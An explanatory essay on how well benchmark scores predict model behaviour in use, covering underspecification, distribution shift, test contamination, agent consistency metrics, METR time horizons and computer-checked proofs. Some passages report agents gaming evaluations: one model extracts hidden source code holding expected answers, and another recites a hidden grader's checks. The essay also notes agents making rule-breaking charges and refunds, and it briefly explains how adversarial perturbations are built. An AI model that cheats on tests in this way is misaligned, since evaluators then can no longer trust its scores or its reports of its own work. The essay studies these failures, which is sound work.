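The spam filter that is right on 99.5% of English mail and 50% of Portuguese mail scored 97% overall when 5% of the mail was in Portuguese. If we accept a loss of five percentage points, the filter is robust to any Portuguese share up to about 15%. We can work this out only because we know its accuracy in each language. For most changes, nobody has the corresponding figures until the model has been run on the new cases.

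### Same score, different behavior

Two models with the same test score can respond differently to the same change. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They argue that underspecification is a key reason models fail in use.

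Even a model with two parameters can have this problem. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows roughly as $e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $\gamma$ is the rate at which infected people recover. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference between the two rates. The values $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ fit exactly as well as $\beta = 0.35$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, even on days held back for testing. But in the standard model, the share of people infected at the same time peaks at

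$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta/\gamma)}{\beta/\gamma},$$

which is 23% for the first pair and 58% for the second.

D'Amour's team trained the same neural network design 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the examples. All 50 networks classified about 76% of the test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy was about 20% and the standard deviation was about 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

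In one experiment, networks that graded eye disease about equally well overall differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. In another, language models with similar scores varied in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations.

Later work on language models is more reassuring about average scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs with different random seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two unusual runs of the largest model. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of an extra training stage on models with 3 billion parameters, using three seeds. In each category of task, the effect had the same direction for all three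 seeds.

Individual answers were less stable. In the PolyPythias runs, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On four-option questions with each option chosen equally often, that would mean giving the same answer about 62% of the time. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates the extreme case for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), in which two versions can each be right 60% of the time but agree on only 20% of cases.

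Models with similar scores can also differ in what they are able to learn next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers, differing only in their seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The final losses were within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using sets of cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them.

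The median model was right 89% of the time on new sets of the same kind, but the models' best accuracy on sets that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. Picking the models with the lowest original loss hardly helped, since only 2 of the 27 models in the lowest tenth were among the 15 that did best on mixed sets.

Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps of the cities. When they supplied the true coordinates, accuracy on mixed sets rose from 17% to 90%, but shuffled coordinates did not help. They also trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal activity, which raised their later accuracy to 27% and 28%, compared with about 7% when they copied its outputs. Copying internal activity also helped in language models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, though the clearest results come from an artificial task in which a good map is exactly what a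 model needs.

These experiments are hard to repeat at the largest scale. The 3-billion-parameter experiments alone used about a trillion tokens of text, too many for the researchers to repeat every comparison. A developer who trains a trillion-parameter model once cannot directly see how much the model would have differed with another random seed.

### Hospitals, shortcuts and attackers

Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so moving from one hospital's images to another's is a natural distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models to recognize breast cancer in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove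 these differences, so random seeds alone do not explain them.

The wolf classifier relied on a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Freiesleben and Grote cite a medical case from 2018, in which John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.931 on new X-rays from these sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

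Sorting the original X-rays by hospital alone would have given 0.861, and networks could identify the hospital from the image almost perfectly. As with the criminal-face photographs, a larger test set from the same sources would not have exposed the problem. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a blog post on the philosophy of statistics, gives the general principle that agreement with data supports a claim only if the test could have shown the claim to be false.

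Using a model can change the cases it is applied to. Borrowers may learn what raises their score in a credit model, and high-risk patients may avoid a hospital that uses a model to decide whom to treat first. Freiesleben and Grote offer these as illustrations, not measurements. A simple calculation suggests why such effects are hard to measure. Suppose a model warns doctors about 100 patients, 80 of whom would develop kidney failure without treatment. If the doctors prevent half of those cases, only 40 of the 100 warnings will seem correct. The model will look much less accurate because the treatment it prompted worked, and retraining it on the new records could lead it to rate such patients as low risk.

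Attackers can choose the change that causes the most errors. In a 2014 experiment, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed every value in the CIFAR-10 photographs by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction increased a network's error. The network misclassified 87% of the altered photographs, with an average confidence of about 97% in its wrong answers. Freiesleben and Grote mention a medical example in which such changes make a network label moles as malignant.

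Some arithmetic explains why ordinary tests miss such inputs. Suppose a model adds up 3,072 color values, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker changes each value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by

$$\frac{3{,}072 \times 0.1}{255} \approx 1.2.$$

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.02. A random test set will therefore almost never contain the harmful combination of changes, even though it gives a good estimate of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

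According to Freiesleben and Grote, the dominant explanation of adversarial examples is that networks use patterns that help prediction but that people cannot recognize. This would make adversarial examples similar to shortcuts, since both depend on features that help on the test set. Common defenses work only against certain attacks.

### Reusing a test set

The failures so far come from a change in the cases. A test score can also be too high for the cases it was supposed to represent, because researchers have used the test set many times. If they test $k$ models fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds for all of them together:

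$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, testing 1,000 models instead of one widens the margin of error only from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. But in practice researchers design new models in response to earlier scores, which this calculation doesn't account for.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues examined whether a decade of reusing the same test sets had made scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet meaningless. They collected new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower than on the original test set for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

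Chance could explain only about one point of the fall on ImageNet. Overuse of the old test set was also an unlikely explanation, because it should have inflated the scores of later models most. In fact, the ranking hardly changed, and the models with the highest old scores lost the least. On CIFAR-10 the relation was roughly

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7,$$

with both accuracies in percent, so each point gained on the old test came with 1.7 points on the new one.

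The most likely cause of the drop in accuracy was a slight difference in the images. Recht and colleagues could reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their new candidate images. This suggests that reusing test sets did little harm, but it casts doubt on the assumption that new data are sampled independently from the same distribution. The researchers carefully repeated a documented procedure and still got a different distribution, on which accuracy fell by an amount they compared to about five years of progress.

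### Training on the test

Training a model on the test questions is much worse than letting its designers see its scores. A score on 10,000 images has 10,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 13 bits, and 100 scores carry at most about 1,300. The correct labels for those images, each one of 1,000 in ImageNet, contain about 100,000 bits.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions can get into training data. Developers may collect copies of the test files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They may also add similar questions during fine-tuning or include the test deliberately. Filters that look for matching strings of words can miss paraphrases and translations.

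Experiments confirm that training on test questions inflates scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six tests. It averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained small language models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, and larger models benefited more. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect.

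Contamination also occurs in models that companies have released. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked question wrong.

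| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval, a programming test | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjusted score does not measure its ability, because it might have solved some of the leaked questions without seeing them beforehand. But its first place is no longer good evidence that it is the best of the four. The counts of leaked questions may also be too low, since the matching rule misses paraphrases. Recht and colleagues could still trust the ranking of image models after years of test reuse, but contamination on this scale makes even the ranking doubtful.

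Models trained to act as agents show related signs. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of programming tasks but only 68.0% when the requirements or starting code were changed. Some of this drop could be because the new versions were harder. A music task gives more direct evidence. The task asked for four-part harmony without specifying the range of each voice, but when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, the model gave the four ranges that a hidden grading program checked.

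### When old accuracy predicts new accuracy

Transfer is often much more regular than these failures suggest. Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of old and new distributions, and usually found that better models on the old data were also better on the new. The pattern is clearest after converting each accuracy with the function $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Many pairs then fit a straight line,

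$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b.$$

For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 84% accuracy on the old data gets 69% on the new data, while one with 97.7% gets 93%.

For 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10 and a re-collected version of it, the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data explained 99.7% of the variation. For 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, the line explained 98.4%. Models of different designs and sizes, with different amounts of training, fell on the same lines.

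This is strong evidence that test scores contain information about new conditions. The old ranking is often good enough for choosing between two image classifiers. But we cannot use the line to predict in advance how accurate either will be, because we need labeled cases from the new distribution to find $a$ and $b$, and to check whether there is a line at all.

For the tumor images, accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new data show no such linear relation, and the relation is weak for some kinds of artificial noise. The two accuracies can even move in opposite directions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data contain many irrelevant features. This suggests a limit to benign overfitting. A model may be able to fit wrong labels with little harm to its accuracy on the old data by using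 features that hardly vary there, but those features may vary much more in the new data.

Training on broader data helps in some cases. D'Amour and colleagues tested networks that had first been trained on a much larger collection of photographs. These networks averaged about 56% accuracy on pixelated images, compared with 20% for networks without that training. Miller and colleagues found mixed results for networks first trained on ImageNet. In recognizing animals in photographs from automatic cameras, these networks followed a different line relating accuracy on old data to accuracy on new data than networks without the earlier training did. On satellite images, both groups followed the same line. On the tumor images, the earlier training did not make accuracy on old data a better guide to accuracy on new data.

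### What counts as unseen data

All these comparisons depend on being able to tell old data from new. Grote and colleagues ask whether that is still possible for a model trained on virtually the whole internet, and how anyone can precisely estimate its performance when its uses have no clear limits.

One response is to test models on text published after their training data ended. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well models predict such text, but notes that a recent date alone does not guarantee that the material was absent from the training data. For example, a new chemistry question may restate a problem from an old textbook.

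A test question can be "unseen" in two senses. It may be absent from the training data, which is enough to rule out simple recall of the answer. Or it may require something the model did not learn from the training data, which is harder to establish because nobody knows exactly what a large model has learned. New questions of a familiar kind are a fair test of a model's ability on that kind, but success on them is little evidence of ability on unfamiliar kinds.

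The definition of robustness does not require us to decide whether a case is inside or outside the training distribution, so we can choose a change, such as a new requirement in a programming task, and measure the resulting loss in performance. This only partly solves the problem, because each result covers only the change tested. People who use a model for many purposes need many such measurements, and some of the changes that matter to them will be ones nobody thought to test.

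### How the five answers fare

Underspecification supports part of Scorzato's argument. Yang and Park's 278 models closely resemble the rivals he describes, with similar accuracy on the available data and different behavior elsewhere. But complexity is not the only cause. Miller and colleagues found that simple methods such as logistic regression lost accuracy in the same pattern as deep networks, and the epidemic model was underspecified with only two parameters. Still, the epidemic model has the advantage that anyone can see from its equation that a measurement of how quickly people recover is missing, which is not possible for the corresponding gap in a network's parameters.

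The learning theorists' guarantees still hold when the test data and the data met in use come from the same source, but the re-collected image tests show how easily that condition fails. Labeling a new sample from the place of use avoids this problem. With 300 independently chosen tissue images from the new hospital, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, easily small enough to tell a model with 95% accuracy from one that is guessing.

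For Durán, the evidence is a reason not to rely on technical performance alone. Medical knowledge would have given grounds to doubt a pneumonia score that depends on the hospital, and outside researchers found the leaked test questions. These indicators are better for raising doubts than for predicting how much accuracy a model will lose. A hospital could not have used general knowledge of tumors to tell whether its model was among those with 95% accuracy or those with 50%.

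The engineers' rules fit the evidence best. The seed experiments show that their caution about changed systems applies even to a model retrained with the same design and data. But engineers can sample only conditions that already exist or that they can imitate, so their tests are weakest against future shifts and inventive attackers.

Yang and Park also provide some of the best support for looking inside models. Ranking models by a simple measurement of internal activity before fine-tuning put 7 of the 15 best in the top tenth, while ranking them by the original loss put only 2 there. The measurement still missed the other 8, and it required knowing the true map of the cities. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared three tools that monitor a network's internal activity for signs of error. One of them had flagged about 61% of wrong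 answers in earlier tests on images, with false alarms on 2% of right ones. But such tools have a more basic limitation, because they are typically built from information about the training data and so apply mainly to inputs that resemble it.

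## Whether more accurate models are also more reliable

Two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking, can both succeed 90% of the time in different ways. A steady agent always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of solving any task each time it tries. A test that runs each task once would give them about the same score.

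Over five runs, the steady agent succeeds every time on 90% of tasks, and the erratic agent on only $0.9^5$, or 59%. People can learn which tasks not to give the steady agent, but the erratic agent might fail at any task. On the other hand, the erratic agent solves almost every task at least once in five tries, while the steady agent still solves only 90%. The erratic agent is therefore the better choice when right answers are easy to recognize and failed attempts do no harm, but the worse choice for tasks like issuing refunds or deleting files, where the first attempt counts.

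Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with a score they call outcome consistency,

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$. A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, and 0 if the result is like a coin toss. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent scores $(2 \times 0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.64$.

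### Fifteen models on two tests

Rabanser and colleagues computed this score and 11 others for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two tests. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other is the airline customer-service test in which reviewers had found many mistakes, so the team used only its 26 sound tasks.

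Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers paraphrased each instruction in five ways, introduced tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed names and formats in the data, such as the date format in a database. They also asked each agent afterwards how confident it was that it had succeeded, and used a language model to look for broken rules.

| Dimension | What the scores measure | Results in recent models |
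|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used | Outcome consistency is still low |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, format changes and paraphrases | Close to the maximum for faults and formats, uneven for paraphrases |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | Calibration is better, discrimination only on customer service |
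| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Far fewer violations, but some serious ones |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on customer service tasks and barely detectable on GAIA.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination is the chance that an agent gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination improved on customer service tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Better calibration has therefore not always helped users decide which results to check.

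Outcome consistency was low for every model. From one run to the next, agents chose similar kinds of action but took them in different orders, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the team's online summary, reports that smaller models were often at least as consistent. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs more varied.

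Recent models also broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The paper notes that companies keep their training methods secret, so outsiders cannot confirm that anyone optimized for calibration or safety. The online summary nevertheless cites progress in both as evidence that deliberate optimization works.

### What the scores reward

Rabanser and colleagues wanted scores that are independent of accuracy, which affects how to interpret their main result. Agents with a 20% and an 80% chance of success on every task both have an outcome consistency of 0.36, although the first succeeds five times out of five on 0.03% of tasks and the second on 33%. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1. Consistency can therefore rise only slightly while the number of failures falls a lot.

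This may also explain part of the result about model size. A small model that fails the hardest tasks every time gets the highest possible consistency score on them, while a larger model that solves them half the time gets the lowest, even though most people would prefer the larger model.

The Brier score, which measures predictability in the overall score, has the same symmetry. Here it is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence scores 0.84, as does an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence.

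The weights also affect which agent ranks as more consistent. Consistency is the average of three scores, for outcomes, actions taken and resources used. An agent that never fails but works in varied ways might score 1, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.63. The erratic agent, which fails one time in ten, scores 0.64 for outcomes. If it scored 0.8 on each of the other two, it would average 0.75 and rank higher. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are subjective and that varied methods are sometimes desirable, and suggest that users leave out whatever does not suit their purpose. They keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

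The team's choice of temperature probably makes the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, and its output varies only because of effects such as rounding, which can change the choice between two tokens that are almost equally probable. The team used zero wherever possible, but people often get better results with a higher setting. Models that reason before answering do not let users change the temperature, so the team ran those at their default settings, which makes it harder to compare their consistency with that of other models.

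Using only five runs per task also makes the agents look more consistent than they are. The erratic agent would get all five runs right on 59% of tasks, and each of those tasks would count as perfectly consistent. Its measured score would average 0.71, although its true score is 0.64.

This does not make the finding wrong. Low consistency is a problem for someone who needs the same request to get the same result, and accuracy alone would not reveal it. But because the finding concerns how failures are distributed, it does not show that newer agents fail as often as older ones.

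### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* reports a different relation between accuracy and consistency. Kelly and colleagues identified 23 simple skills, such as counting objects, from about 500 questions taken from social media posts, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. They then wrote new questions that each test one skill. One question asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

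A question qualified only if ordinary people could answer it easily, a wrong answer would look absurd, and at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The final exam has 544 questions covering 20 of the skills.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently. Among 12 representative models, the lowest consistency score was 18.6%, yet all 12 scored at least 98.5% when one success in several tries was enough. The models differed mainly in how often they answered correctly.

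On this exam, the most accurate models were also among the most consistent. This is compatible with the results for agents. When accuracy is already high, further gains leave less room for inconsistency, whereas an agent that starts to solve tasks it used to fail may become less consistent at first. Also, none of the exam's scores go up when a model fails consistently.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so their exam contains a disproportionate number of questions that models tend to get wrong. Its 2% to 4% error rate should therefore not be taken as the rate at which these models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the errors, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. Someone who uses a model only for text should expect a different error rate from someone who uses it to read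 photographs.

### Success on longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studies how success depends on the length of a task, meaning how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers run each agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve to the results. In its usual form, the curve is

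$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls $h$ the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons as they stood in METR's data in October 2026. The last column below gives the success rate that the curve implies for a one-hour task, calculated from those horizons.

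| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 79% |
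| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 91% |

The 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. The two can also rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, so it was no more dependable on one-hour tasks. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this could be due to chance.

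Over a longer period, the two horizons have grown at about the same rate. Although the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant, models have become more reliable on tasks of a fixed length. The implied failure rate on one-hour tasks fell from 23% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 9% for the early Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve gives a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes for the early Mythos Preview. That figure depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve, but it gives an idea of how far a 17-hour horizon is from dependable work.

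*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new set of tasks are estimates, because few people have spent weeks doing the tasks for comparison.

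Cheating makes the longest time horizons hard to interpret. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's 50% time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. A more capable model may be better at finding such shortcuts, so its measured accuracy could rise without any gain in reliability.

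### How small errors compound

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to complete many steps in a row. One reason is that each step is another chance to fail. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting every step right is the product of their success rates, as with the spam filter's 100 emails. The table gives this chance.

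| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change its score on an ordinary test of single steps, but it raises the chance of success on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. Small gains in accuracy can therefore make a model much more reliable on long tasks.

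Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is too pessimistic when agents can correct themselves. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.5% of steps stay uncorrected, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 90%. Errors may also be correlated. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail on the same cases, so multiplying the agents' separate success rates gives the wrong rate for the group.

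METR's data do not fit constant independent errors either. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8$, or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon, but the measured ratios are all higher. This is likely because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an agent fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Although it succeeded only about half the time on these tasks, its outcome consistency was therefore at least 0.67, which makes it more like the steady agent than the erratic one.

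### From repeated runs to future use

Repeated runs give direct evidence of how an agent would perform on the same tasks under the same conditions, but a few runs of a single task are only weak evidence. By the engineers' formula for tests without failures, five successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 45% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% would take about 300 successes in a row.

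The number of different tasks limits how precisely we can estimate a model's average score. If we treat GAIA's 165 tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 26 airline tasks, the margin is about 27 points. Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for adding new ones. Comparisons between models on the same tasks can be more precise, so the broad pattern that Rabanser and colleagues found is better supported than any one model's score.

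Rabanser and colleagues say that the engineering definition of reliability does not yet apply to general-purpose agents, which limits how far the results can be extended to other tasks. The definition requires a clear definition of failure, known frequencies for the different kinds of request, and stated operating conditions. None of these is settled for an agent that might encounter any web page or instruction. Rabanser and colleagues describe their scores as a working measure to use while the field develops such definitions. The scores can show that one agent is more consistent than another on a given test, but not how likely either is to complete a month of work without a serious error.

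Pan and colleagues make similar demands of any claim of reliability. They count a right answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and count stopping to ask for help as a success if the system lacks necessary information. A success rate based only on final answers would miss both cases.

The scores may not carry over to actual work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models that top its index of general capability.

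*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with figures extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the horizons for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The companies chose and scored their tasks differently from METR, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a company deciding what to delegate would learn more from results on its own tasks than from METR's curve.

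### Whether enough capability would make reliability measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measures unless accuracy is perfect, in reply to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. A model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully state 100% confidence every time. But current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tests, and researchers keep writing harder ones. At equal accuracy, an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to debug and to use safely than one that fails different tasks each time.

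For consistency, the objection is stronger than this reply implies, because high accuracy nearly guarantees consistency well before accuracy is perfect. At any given accuracy $a$, outcome consistency is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, which gives a minimum of $(2a-1)^2$. At 90% accuracy this minimum is 0.64, the erratic agent's score. At 99% it is 0.96, and an agent must then succeed five times out of five on at least 95% of tasks.

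Results on harder tests do not rebut this point, because people may go on using models for the easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* is better evidence for the reply, because its questions are easy and the best models still answer them less consistently than automated work might require.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a comparable minimum on the other dimensions, so they need their own tests. An agent that handles 99.9% of refunds correctly still makes ten errors in 10,000, and it matters whether those refunds are a cent off or go to strangers. An agent can also score highly on a set of tasks and do much worse when people word the same requests differently.

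Greater capability may eventually provide most of the consistency people want on tasks of a fixed length. If METR's curve for the early Mythos Preview kept its shape, four more doublings of the horizon would raise success on one-hour tasks from 91% to about 99%. That would take a little over a year at the latest doubling rate, and each further tenfold cut in failures would take about as long again. But people tend to give more capable agents longer tasks, and if they always assign tasks at the agent's 50% horizon, half will fail however capable the agent becomes.

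## Whether outside checks can stand in for a reliable model

An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if something else catches its failures before they do harm. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they find out whether it is right. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it agreed with experiments, so they did not need to know how reliable its source was.

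Scorzato applies this distinction to neural networks. When a network proposes a new material, writes a line of code or flags a suspicious payment, and someone then verifies the output, the reliability of the result depends on the verification. The network only has to make the search faster. This works very well in some fields and badly in others, depending mostly on how good the check is and how much time and money it takes.

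### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics has the best outside checks. The proof assistant Lean verifies proofs written in a formal language. Its kernel, a small part of the program, confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. If the kernel is correct, a proof it accepts is valid no matter who or what wrote it.

In August 2026, dozens of agents running one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any integer $n$ greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, this took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those failures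 wasted time and computing power, but they could not put an error into the finished proof, because Lean rejects steps that do not follow logically.

Human reviewers are slow and can miss errors. Andrew Wiles presented the first serious proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Reviewers checked it intensively for two months before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles another year to repair.

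The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Scientific American puts the proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, one Lean user thought it would be hopeless to ask people to convert such a long proof into Lean. The user suggested it as a standard challenge for AI instead, because its arguments need much less machinery than those for Fermat's Last Theorem.

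### What a checked proof leaves open

People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. If its kernel and axioms are sound, Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement, but it will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For example, if someone accidentally restricted Fermat's Last Theorem to exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof of that case, which Fermat knew how to prove. Anthropic guarded against such mistakes by running a program that compared its statement of the theorem with the one already in Mathlib.

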